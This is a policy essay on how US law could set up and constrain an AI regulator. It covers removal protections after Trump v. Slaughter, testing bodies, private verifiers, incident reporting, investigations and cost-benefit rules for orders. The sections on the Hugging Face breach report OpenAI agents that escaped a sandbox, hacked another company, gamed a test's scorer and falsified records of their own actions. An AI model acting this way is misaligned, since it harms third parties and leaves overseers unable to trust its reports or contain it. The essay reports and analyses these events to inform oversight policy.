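Congress could once bar the president from dismissing an agency's head except for stated causes, a rule called removal protection. For example, it divided the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, among five commissioners with seven-year terms, whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

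The constitutional basis for protecting commissioners from removal was always uneasy. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired an FTC commissioner without stating a cause. The Court distinguished the cases by the work each official did. It considered a postmaster plainly part of the executive branch, but it described the FTC's duties as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the commission exercised no executive power. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protections.

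The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces how later rulings weakened that reasoning. In 1988 the Court said that the FTC's powers would by then be considered executive, at least to some degree. Between 2010 and 2024 it repeatedly refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to new kinds of agency, though it left the decision standing.

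Trump forced the courts to rule on removal protections by dismissing dozens of officials who had them. In March 2025 he fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, on the grounds that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. NOTUS reports that a second Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, sued with her but later withdrew to look for other work. The lower courts sided with Slaughter because only the Supreme Court could overturn its own precedent.

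On June 29, 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the FTC's removal protection violates the Constitution, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officers who use some of that power must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them on behalf of the United States, and the Court considered all of these powers executive.

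Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that the Constitution has no clause about removing such officials and that its drafters never debated the subject at their convention. Independent agencies had existed since 1887. The three also asked why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should be an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' removal protection because of the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow and emphasises that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency could hardly claim the central bank's history.

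### What an independent AI agency could still be

*Slaughter* directly concerns only the FTC, but its reasoning covers any agency that enforces a law against private parties. That would clearly include a commission that could order a developer to withdraw a model. Congress could still give such a commission five members with fixed terms, but the president could fire members because of how they voted.

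It is less clear whether Congress can give removal protection to the head of a body that only tests models and publishes the results. *Slaughter* left open whether an office with no executive power can have such protection, and a testing body plausibly qualifies because its results bind nobody. That argument would weaken if a law attached duties to the results, for instance by forbidding the sale of any model that failed a test. The Court also did not settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department secretary, and the head of a testing unit might be one. Giving an AI agency in the United States more power therefore reduces its chance of legal independence.

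The Congressional Research Service describes other tools available to Congress. Congress can require Senate confirmation of the agency's head. It can also set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for the agency to act, as it does for the National Transportation Safety Board. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes to act would give the minority a veto.

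These measures are meant to keep an agency from acting without good reason, but they don't make it act when it should. A four-vote rule could have stopped a badly supported order against Fable 5. It could not make a commission act against a dangerous model that the president wanted to leave on sale, and it might prevent the commission from acting in a real emergency. In June officials acted within a day, but a commission with two vacant seats might not have been able to vote.

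### Independence or presidential control

The argument for presidential control is based on accountability. The Court quotes James Madison, who told the first Congress that junior officers should depend on senior ones, senior ones on the president, and the president on the community. This is close to the chain of delegation that Bovens describes. If a commission of experts wrongly shuts down a product that millions of people use, voters cannot remove the experts, and under the old rule the president could not readily do so either. People who objected to the Fable order at least knew which administration was responsible. The Court also says that freedom from the president often makes an agency more obedient to Congress.

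Supporters of independence argue that a president may be tempted to influence a danger finding to spare a favored developer, punish a disfavored one or avoid bad news before an election. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that the hope is to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" make policy for the public. The Anthropic case shows why independence matters even when officials act in good faith. The company was already in court against the Pentagon when it received the order. Even if the evidence of danger was sound, the administration could not prove that the dispute had played no part, because everyone who had weighed the evidence answered to the same president.

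Elections are also a weak check on a single technical decision. A voter who disliked the order might still have voted for the president because of taxes and immigration. That voter also could not have known whether the order was justified without seeing the test results.

The case for political control seems stronger for orders than for tests. Issuing an order means weighing the risk of a cyberattack against the loss of a useful product, and it is reasonable to want an elected official to answer for that choice. Tests address factual questions, such as whether a model can write a working attack, and the answers should not depend on who won the last election. A legislature could therefore protect the testers and their right to publish, leave the order to an official whom the president can dismiss, and require that official to explain any departure from the testers' findings. In the United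 States, the White House has instead increased its control over the body that runs the tests.

### Evaluators without powers in other countries

It is already common abroad to separate the testing of AI systems from the power to issue orders, though usually without the duty to respond. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that almost every government evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

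The sample consists of twenty jurisdictions that are not home to any developer of frontier models, including the European Union, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but by outside estimates neither company has trained a model with enough computing power to count as a frontier developer. The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and proposed legislation, and recorded each provision about general-purpose AI separately. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area.

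Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. About four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have mostly built the capacity to observe AI models without imposing duties on the companies that make them.

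The study is a working paper with data as of July 30, 2026, and its dataset is still under revision. It leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, so it cannot show how a government behaves when it has direct authority over one. Counting provisions also gives a minor clause the same weight as a major one. Legal texts don't show the influence a body has in practice, such as when a developer delays a release after a private warning. An evaluator without powers may even see more, because a developer has less to fear from giving it access. But the finding does suggest that the American center is weak for reasons beyond Trump's administration, since governments find it much easier to fund a laboratory than to give it authority over a large company.

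### A body like FINRA

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a different arrangement, after developers complained that the government's interventions were improvised. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. FINRA supervises American brokerage firms, which fund it. It is formally outside the government, but its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which can overturn FINRA's disciplinary decisions.

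Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in the same week. He proposed a board of independent technical experts to review models, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. The board would work with government agencies and national laboratories to design tests for cyber and biological dangers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who seldom agree about AI, all praised the idea.

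The main attraction of a body outside the civil service is money. Developers can afford computers and salaries that a unit with $10 million a year cannot, and such a body could offer pay closer to theirs. It would also give companies known tests and procedures instead of a phone call and a 90-minute deadline.

Several parts of the comparison are doubtful. FINRA's penalties matter because brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, whereas Bloomberg describes the AI plan as closer in spirit to the voluntary system of June 2. If developers could decline to join or leave after a bad result, the body would in effect be an evaluator rather than a regulator. The SEC also has no special knowledge of AI, and it usually deals with companies that sell shares to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held in July.

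Making the new body private would not remove the president's influence either, because SEC commissioners would supervise it and, after *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss them at will. The Supreme Court ruled on a related design in 2010, when it struck down the double layer of removal protection for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that regulates auditors under the SEC.

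In July, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had the plan, and Trump had not reviewed it. Officials had not decided how to fund the body or what its tests would cover. In September, Trump instead asked leading developers for what he called "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check their compliance.

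### Private verifiers with a public licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want private organisations to do much of the checking. They released a draft of a broad AI law for comment on June 4 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that the draft would write the testing center into law and let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. The center would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which is ten times its present budget and more than its British counterpart receives. A later secretary could no longer abolish the center by memo, though the director would still depend on the secretary.

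The center would license "independent verification organizations", private bodies without ties to the developers they audit. Every large developer would have to hire one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A group of House Democrats who had been working on AI policy refused to support the draft, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

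On July 23 the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the science committee also due to consider parts of it.

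The June draft would have had verifiers confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework, which a company with a lax framework could easily do. Under the bill, they would also assess whether the frameworks of "very large" developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The verifiers would still be evaluators, and the Commerce Secretary would have the power to issue emergency orders.

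Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this division because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law and amend them whenever the technology changed. That is a serious advantage because a test can become obsolete within months. The division also leaves private organisations to decide in practice what "adequate" means, at least until the government overrules one of them.

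### Capture and the defences against it

A regulator that is protected from the president can still be captured by the companies it regulates, usually without bribery. The companies have the information and equipment the regulator needs, and the jobs its staff may want later. They also talk to the regulator every week, while the public gets involved only after something has gone wrong. Biometric Update reports that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy.

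The testing center is exposed to industry influence even though it is part of the government. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The staff and computing power Anthropic promised after the Fable dispute are useful to the center, which has little money, but they make it partly dependent on a company whose products it tests. The center also promotes the industry abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. Congress could also separate testing from promotion here at little cost.

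In a body like FINRA, the developers would provide the funding and help set the standards. They might agree on tests they all pass, or on tests too expensive for a new competitor to afford. One member could also use the body against another. Amazon, which raised the alarm about Fable 5, also develops its own models. Hassabis's board of independent experts would partly address these problems if someone other than the developers chose the experts.

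Private verifiers have the most obvious conflict of interest, because the developer hires the organisation that judges it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and could take their business to a more generous agency. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, regards competition among verifiers as a strength because it would encourage better methods. Whether it would depends on what developers want, and a developer that hopes to release a model next month may prefer a quick, lenient verifier to a better one.

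As a safeguard, Fathom would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved poor. According to the policy tracker PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act also contains rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor whether the market has enough verifiers. A threat to revoke a licence is not credible if only two or three organisations can do the work. Officials may also not learn that a verifier was too lenient until after an attack. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no verifier could lose a client by writing a harsh report.

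Publishing evaluations helps with every one of these forms, because outside experts can then notice a weak test or a conclusion that does not follow from the results, whoever paid for the work. Some details have to stay secret, because a full account of a successful jailbreak would help attackers. But an evaluator can usually publish its methods and overall findings without those details, as the center still does for Chinese models.

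## How an agency establishes that an AI system is dangerous

Before acting against Fable 5 in June 2026, officials had Amazon's report, a quick check by the NSA and a few calls with Anthropic. An agency can draw on other sources, but most of the evidence originates with the developer, which has the model, the records of its behaviour and the staff who understand both. A month later, two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked another company. Federal and state officials then had to find out what had happened, which tested most of the methods available to them.

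### Tests before release

Before a release, a developer can give an evaluator the model, its own test results or both. The evaluator has to trust that customers will get the same model with the same safeguards. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that it tests a model's cyber skills with the safeguards switched off, to learn the most it can do. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but the result does not describe the product on sale, so an agency that receives a score needs to know which version was tested.

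The test itself may also be faulty. In ExploitGym, the set of tasks OpenAI was using in July, a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. OpenAI later invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the models had worked out within hours how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking in. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how a model had obtained its flag, so the trick would have worked. An agency that saw only the scores could have credited the models with break-ins they never performed, and missed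 their ability to defeat the test.

An agency also cannot test a model that nobody submits. In *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, Coleman (2026) writes that the voluntary White House framework encourages companies to share models close to their public release, and complains that much of the process remains secret. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a system built around releases would not have covered it.

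### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on the prototype inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Many copies of the models worked as agents, pursuing tasks on their own with software tools. From July 8, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into its systems, using login details that people had accidentally exposed online and other flaws they found along the way. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

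OpenAI had received warnings before the breakout. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, monitoring software flagged agents probing the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed the tests on July 7, one day before the breakout. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts with hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

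The first known report to the government came from the victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when the two companies compared stolen credentials, and told the public the next day. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This leaves unclear whether officials heard from OpenAI before the public did. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on July 23 that the FBI had declined to comment.

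No single body was responsible for finding out what went wrong, so several took on part of the work. In early August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and California's attorney general announced an investigation. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The detailed public accounts, however, came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the researchers OpenAI had given access.

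### Incident reports

US federal law does not require AI developers to file incident reports, which notify the government that something has gone wrong. Congress has not defined an incident or decided who should investigate one (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026), and the White House framework has no process for public reporting.

California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws that define a "critical safety incident" identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied that definition to the breach soon after it happened. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must demonstrate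 "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet the first two conditions, but considered the third the hardest to satisfy because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

California's emergency office also concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The best evidence of deception became public 16 days later, when METR published its report. It showed that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts contained false entries. The falsifications were small and meant to fool an automated scorer, so the breach might still have fallen short of the threshold.

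Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize such a law for being circular. A developer must report an event only if it involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, but officials often cannot know whether it did until they have the information a report would contain. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals an advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or shows that safeguards failed. That would produce more reports of minor events, but the burden is small because the existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. A developer could send a brief notice first and the details once the emergency was over.

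Even a broad duty depends on the developer noticing the event. OpenAI's security staff received the decisive alert on July 19, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The first explanation may also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they could already produce the flags and wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. The repair depends on which explanation is right, because a developer can stop the theft of answers by guarding them better, but if agents are trying to beat the scorer on impossible tasks, it has reason to fix the tasks.

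Voluntary disclosure gives an agency uneven information. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. A company that volunteers details invites more questions than one that stays silent, which is a good reason to require the same disclosures from every company.

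### Whistleblowers, victims and competitors

An employee can tell an agency about something the developer has not reported or its managers have not understood. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another in early July. Someone who had handled the June 27 alert could have told an agency about it weeks before the breach. The Next Web notes that California's law protects whistleblowers.

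A whistleblower may provide documents or only a recollection. The agency must trust that the person understood what they saw, including other teams' decisions. An employee with a grievance can mislead it, as can an honest one who saw an alarming test and never learned that colleagues had fixed the problem. A tip is therefore most useful for showing an agency which records to demand. Leaks to the press work similarly. In its letter to OpenAI, the coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) linked to a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the hack for a week. OpenAI's timeline later supported their account.

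A victim has better records of the attack than of the attacker. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, but it could not tell from its records that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in May.

Competitors have the skill and computing power to demonstrate a flaw, and an agency can repeat their demonstration, which it cannot do with a witness's memory. But a competitor chooses whose product to examine and which results to pass on, so an agency that relies on its evidence alone may punish whichever developer rivals watch most closely. The agency should therefore check for itself whether other models can do the same things, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. It should do this before it acts or, at the latest, while a short-term order is in force.

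### Subpoenas and the FTC investigation

A subpoena compels a company to hand over documents or a person to testify. The FTC has this power but no special responsibility for AI, so its 2026 investigation tests how far general powers can substitute for a law written for AI.

The commission opened the investigation in the summer, and a spokesperson confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each 50-page demand covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On October 26 the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name, had also received demands for testimony.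 The commission has said that it will send demands to more organisations.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic had complained in the filing for its share offering that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It also warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The demand for testimony arrived on the day Anthropic began pitching the offering to investors. Curi thinks the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the complaint.

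The evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI received a subpoena of the same length, and people at other companies must testify too. But the commission has named only Anthropic as a target of the testimony demands, although OpenAI had the more serious public incident. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners who approve such demands, so they cannot point to their independence as an answer. A better answer would be to publish the criteria the commission uses to choose its targets.

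The bigger weakness is that consumer law is poorly suited to the danger. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but OpenAI's customers lost no data in July, and the prototype was never on sale. The commission would have an easier case if a company had advertised safeguards it knew did not work, which would explain why it asked for marketing materials. Alabama has the same difficulty because its subpoena also rests on consumer protection law. A consumer protection case could end in a penalty for misleading customers without anyone deciding whether the model was dangerous.

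General investigations can also be slow. Claims Journal (2025) reported in September that the FTC had been examining since 2023 whether ChatGPT violated consumer protection law. The article also describes the FTC's separate 6(b) power to demand information for a market study. These studies can take years, but the commission may use what it learns to open an investigation.

A subpoena gives an agency records that the developer made for its own purposes, often before anyone expected a dispute, so they are more candid than a report prepared for the agency. The agency still has to trust that the company interpreted the request fairly and searched properly. A company can hide an important file among many others, and its staff may write less down once they expect investigators to read it. A subpoena also can't produce records of problems that nobody noticed. Investigators can fill some gaps through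 testimony, for example by asking who decided to continue a test and what that person knew.

### Inspecting the developer's records on site

An inspector at the developer's offices can search records directly and question the staff who made them. No American agency has published such an inspection of the July breach. METR and Redwood Research did the closest equivalent, but they had no legal power and depended on OpenAI's permission.

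Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They learned only on the third visit that a name on the board, which they had taken for a phase of a project, belonged to an agent that was organising much of the work.

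OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. That excluded the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They stated that it had not, except where the text noted otherwise. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. They also wrote that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their choices about wording and redactions.

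Critics rightly say that such a study is not as independent as an official inquiry. But it corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motives and published evidence of falsified records that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private. Its main limitation is the choice of questions. A finding of fault would depend on what OpenAI knew and when, and Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that this remains unanswered.

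Legal power would solve only some of these problems. An inspector with a warrant could ask about May, but the transcripts would still be too long for people to read. The METR team delegated much of the reading to AI agents it described as often unreliable. An inspector therefore has to trust both the records and the software that summarises them, and in July the systems under investigation had altered some of the records. It would help to keep logs where the model cannot reach them, copy them as soon as an incident begins, and have people check a random sample of the agents' summaries.

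### A separate investigator

The Decoder reports that METR has urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the obvious model. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could investigate accidents without answering to the department whose rules might have contributed to them. The board can subpoena records and inspect wreckage, and the transportation secretary must reply to any recommendations it makes to the department.

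The separation proved useful after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The board criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, but it also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicles as a contributing factor. A state agency investigating the crash on its own would have had a reason to leave that out. An AI evaluator investigating an attack would have a similar reason to leave out that its own test had missed the danger.

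The NTSB also depends on companies for expertise. It lets manufacturers and operators supply technical staff to an investigation, but not lawyers. The board decides what to publish. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash because the company had released information about the case, although Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. In the METR study, by contrast, the company under investigation decided what information the researchers could publish.

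Another advantage is that people can be more candid with the board. US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so an engineer can explain a mistake without those conclusions being used as evidence in such a suit. A regulator that can fine the company has more trouble getting candid explanations. The regulator and the courts can still collect their own evidence, so the separation does not give the company immunity.

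The board's approach fits AI less well in two respects. Its inquiries often last more than a year, and the one into the Uber crash took about 20 months. By then, a developer would have replaced the AI model under investigation several times. An AI investigator would need to publish early findings, as the board often does, and update them. The evidence is also easier to lose. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. This was reasonable for safety, but it prevented the outside researchers from running the prototype to test their explanations. A law could require the developer to preserve such a model and its logs under conditions the investigator controls. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two House members introduced on July 23, would at least require companies to report incidents and keep forensic records (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down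 'rogue' AI models*).

A separate investigator's purpose would be to explain a failure. Its work would come too late for the first decision about a running system, so an official would still have to decide whether that system is dangerous. The investigator's work would help officials judge the next system and help a legislature judge whether the last decision was sound.

### What a legal standard has to settle

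To establish that a model is legally dangerous, an agency needs more than evidence that the model can write a working attack. A statute has to specify what kind of harm counts, how large and how probable it must be, and whether the agency must compare the model with others already available. It also has to specify who must prove the case and who decides. Existing laws and bills differ widely on these points, partly because a finding of danger has different consequences under each.

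| Law or bill | What the finding leads to | Harm | Probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A report to the state | Actual injury, or deception of the developer that raises the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "materially increased" risk, without a figure | The developer, in the first instance |
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | A request that the developer reduce the risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | A "serious and substantiated concern" | The European Commission |
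| US Federal Trade Commission Act, on unfair practices | A case against the company | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The practice "causes or is likely to cause" it | The commission, and the courts if the company contests the case |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An order to shut down or limit the model | "Catastrophic harm" | The system is capable of causing it | The homeland security secretary, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |

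California sets a high threshold for requiring a developer to send a short report, whereas the Kill Switch bill, as Stan describes it, would let an official shut down a model that is merely "capable" of catastrophe. "Capable" refers to what a system could do, not how likely it is to do it, so a capable enough model might always qualify. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the power would apply in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. It also reports that the government's cybersecurity agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so much of the standard would depend on that agency's rules.

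The export rules used in June are even looser. They allow the Commerce Department to require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a forbidden use. This wording lets the department decide how large and how likely the harm must be, and what, if anything, to compare it with.

The EU standard comes closest to requiring a comparison with other models, because it concerns risks specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. If a small, old model can do the same thing, as Anthropic reported of the demonstration in the Fable case, the Commission would struggle to call the risk specific to the newer model. The American unfairness test does not mention other products, but it requires the FTC to weigh benefits, which could include using a model to find and repair flaws.

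The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. A medicine stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. Most consumer products go on sale without prior approval, and the government must prove its case to remove them. Applied to AI, the first approach would delay many harmless models, and the second would leave a dangerous one running while officials gather evidence that the developer holds. A legislature could combine the two by requiring the agency to show specific grounds for concern, and then requiring the developer to produce the test results that could dispel it.

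An agency should have to meet a strict standard of proof for facts, but a lower probability of harm should be enough when the harm would be grave and the agency's order lasts only a short time. The agency can test whether a model has a certain ability, so it is reasonable to require proof that the model probably has it. If the agency also had to prove that a catastrophe would probably follow, it could not act on a 10 percent chance of a very large one.

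### Weighing an order against the harm

A simple calculation shows how low that probability can be. Let C be the cost of an order, H the harm that officials fear, p the probability of that harm without an order, and r the share of it that the order would avert. The expected benefit of the order is p × r × H. The order is worth its cost when this exceeds C, or:

p > C / (rH)

Suppose the feared harm is $10 billion and an order would avert half of it, so rH is $5 billion. If the order costs $50 million a day in lost sales and lost use, a three-day order costs $150 million and is justified if p is above 3 percent. A thirty-day order costs $1.5 billion and is justified only if p is above 30 percent. These thresholds assume that both orders avert the same amount of harm. In practice, a longer order may avert more, and each extra day should then reduce the expected harm by at least the $50 million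 it costs. If p is 10 percent, one more day must avert at least another 5 percent of the $10 billion harm.

The availability of similar models affects r, the share of the harm that an order averts. If attackers would switch to a similar model, r might be only 5 percent. The three-day order would then be justified only if p were above 30 percent, and the 30-day order would never be justified, because p would have to exceed 100 percent. An agency should therefore test the developer's claim that its rivals sell the same capability. r can also be negative if the order mostly takes the model away from people who use it for defence.

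The rule treats all losses as equal sums of money. Sales lost in three days are partly recoverable, though some customers may not return. Deaths are irreversible, and so is the theft of a model's weights, which the thief can copy without limit. An agency may reasonably value such harms above their market price. It should disclose when it does, because a large enough estimate of harm (H) can justify almost any order. If officials raise the feared harm from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the threshold for the 30-day order falls from 30 percent to 0.3 percent.

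The calculation also ignores what officials can learn while an order is in force. Suppose p is 10 percent, which is high enough to justify a three-day order but not a 30-day one. Tests during those three days might have a 20 percent chance of raising the estimate to 40 percent and an 80 percent chance of lowering it to 2.5 percent. Extending the order by 27 days would require a probability above 27 percent, so the agency would extend it in the first case and lift it in the second. A short order is therefore worth more than the harm it directly averts, provided that someone runs the tests.

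Disagreement about p is harder to resolve because nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. If the developer's experts estimate 1 percent and the agency's estimate 20 percent, the three-day order passes only on the agency's estimate, and the 30-day order fails on both. A court or minister can therefore reject the 30-day order without settling the disagreement. For the three-day order, the law has to specify whose estimate prevails and how good the evidence behind it must be. Averaging the two estimates would hide the possibility that one side knows something the other doesn't.

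The rule also does not account for the fact that the developer and its customers bear C, while the victims of an attack would bear H. Written estimates of all four quantities would let a later reviewer see which assumption determined the decision, though the decision would still require judgment.

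## Orders to fix, restrict or shut down an AI system

An agency that finds a model dangerous must decide what to order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export licence requirement, which resulted in a worldwide shutdown. A law written for AI could let an agency issue milder orders that do less harm to the developer and its customers. The agency would need a way to check that the developer had obeyed each order.

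### From a written plan to a halt in training

| Order | What the developer must do | How an agency can check |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for a plan | Explain the danger and propose a remedy by a set date | Compare the plan with the developer's internal records and test results |
| Required fix | Remove or block the dangerous behaviour | Repeat the original attack, then try variations |
| Extra monitoring | Record and review risky use, and report what it finds | Send in test requests and see whether the developer reports them |
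| Limits on users or functions | Cut off some customers or switch off some abilities | Try accounts and requests that should fail; inspect access logs |
| Delay of release | Keep a finished model from customers until a set date or until it passes a test | Inspect logs for early customers and for use by the developer's own staff |
| Recall | Withdraw a released version and move customers to a safer one | Check which version answers requests; ask customers |
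| Shutdown | Stop running the model for anyone | Send requests; inspect servers and computing records |
| Halt to training | Stop the work that makes a model more capable | Inspect records of computing jobs, electricity use and saved copies of the model |

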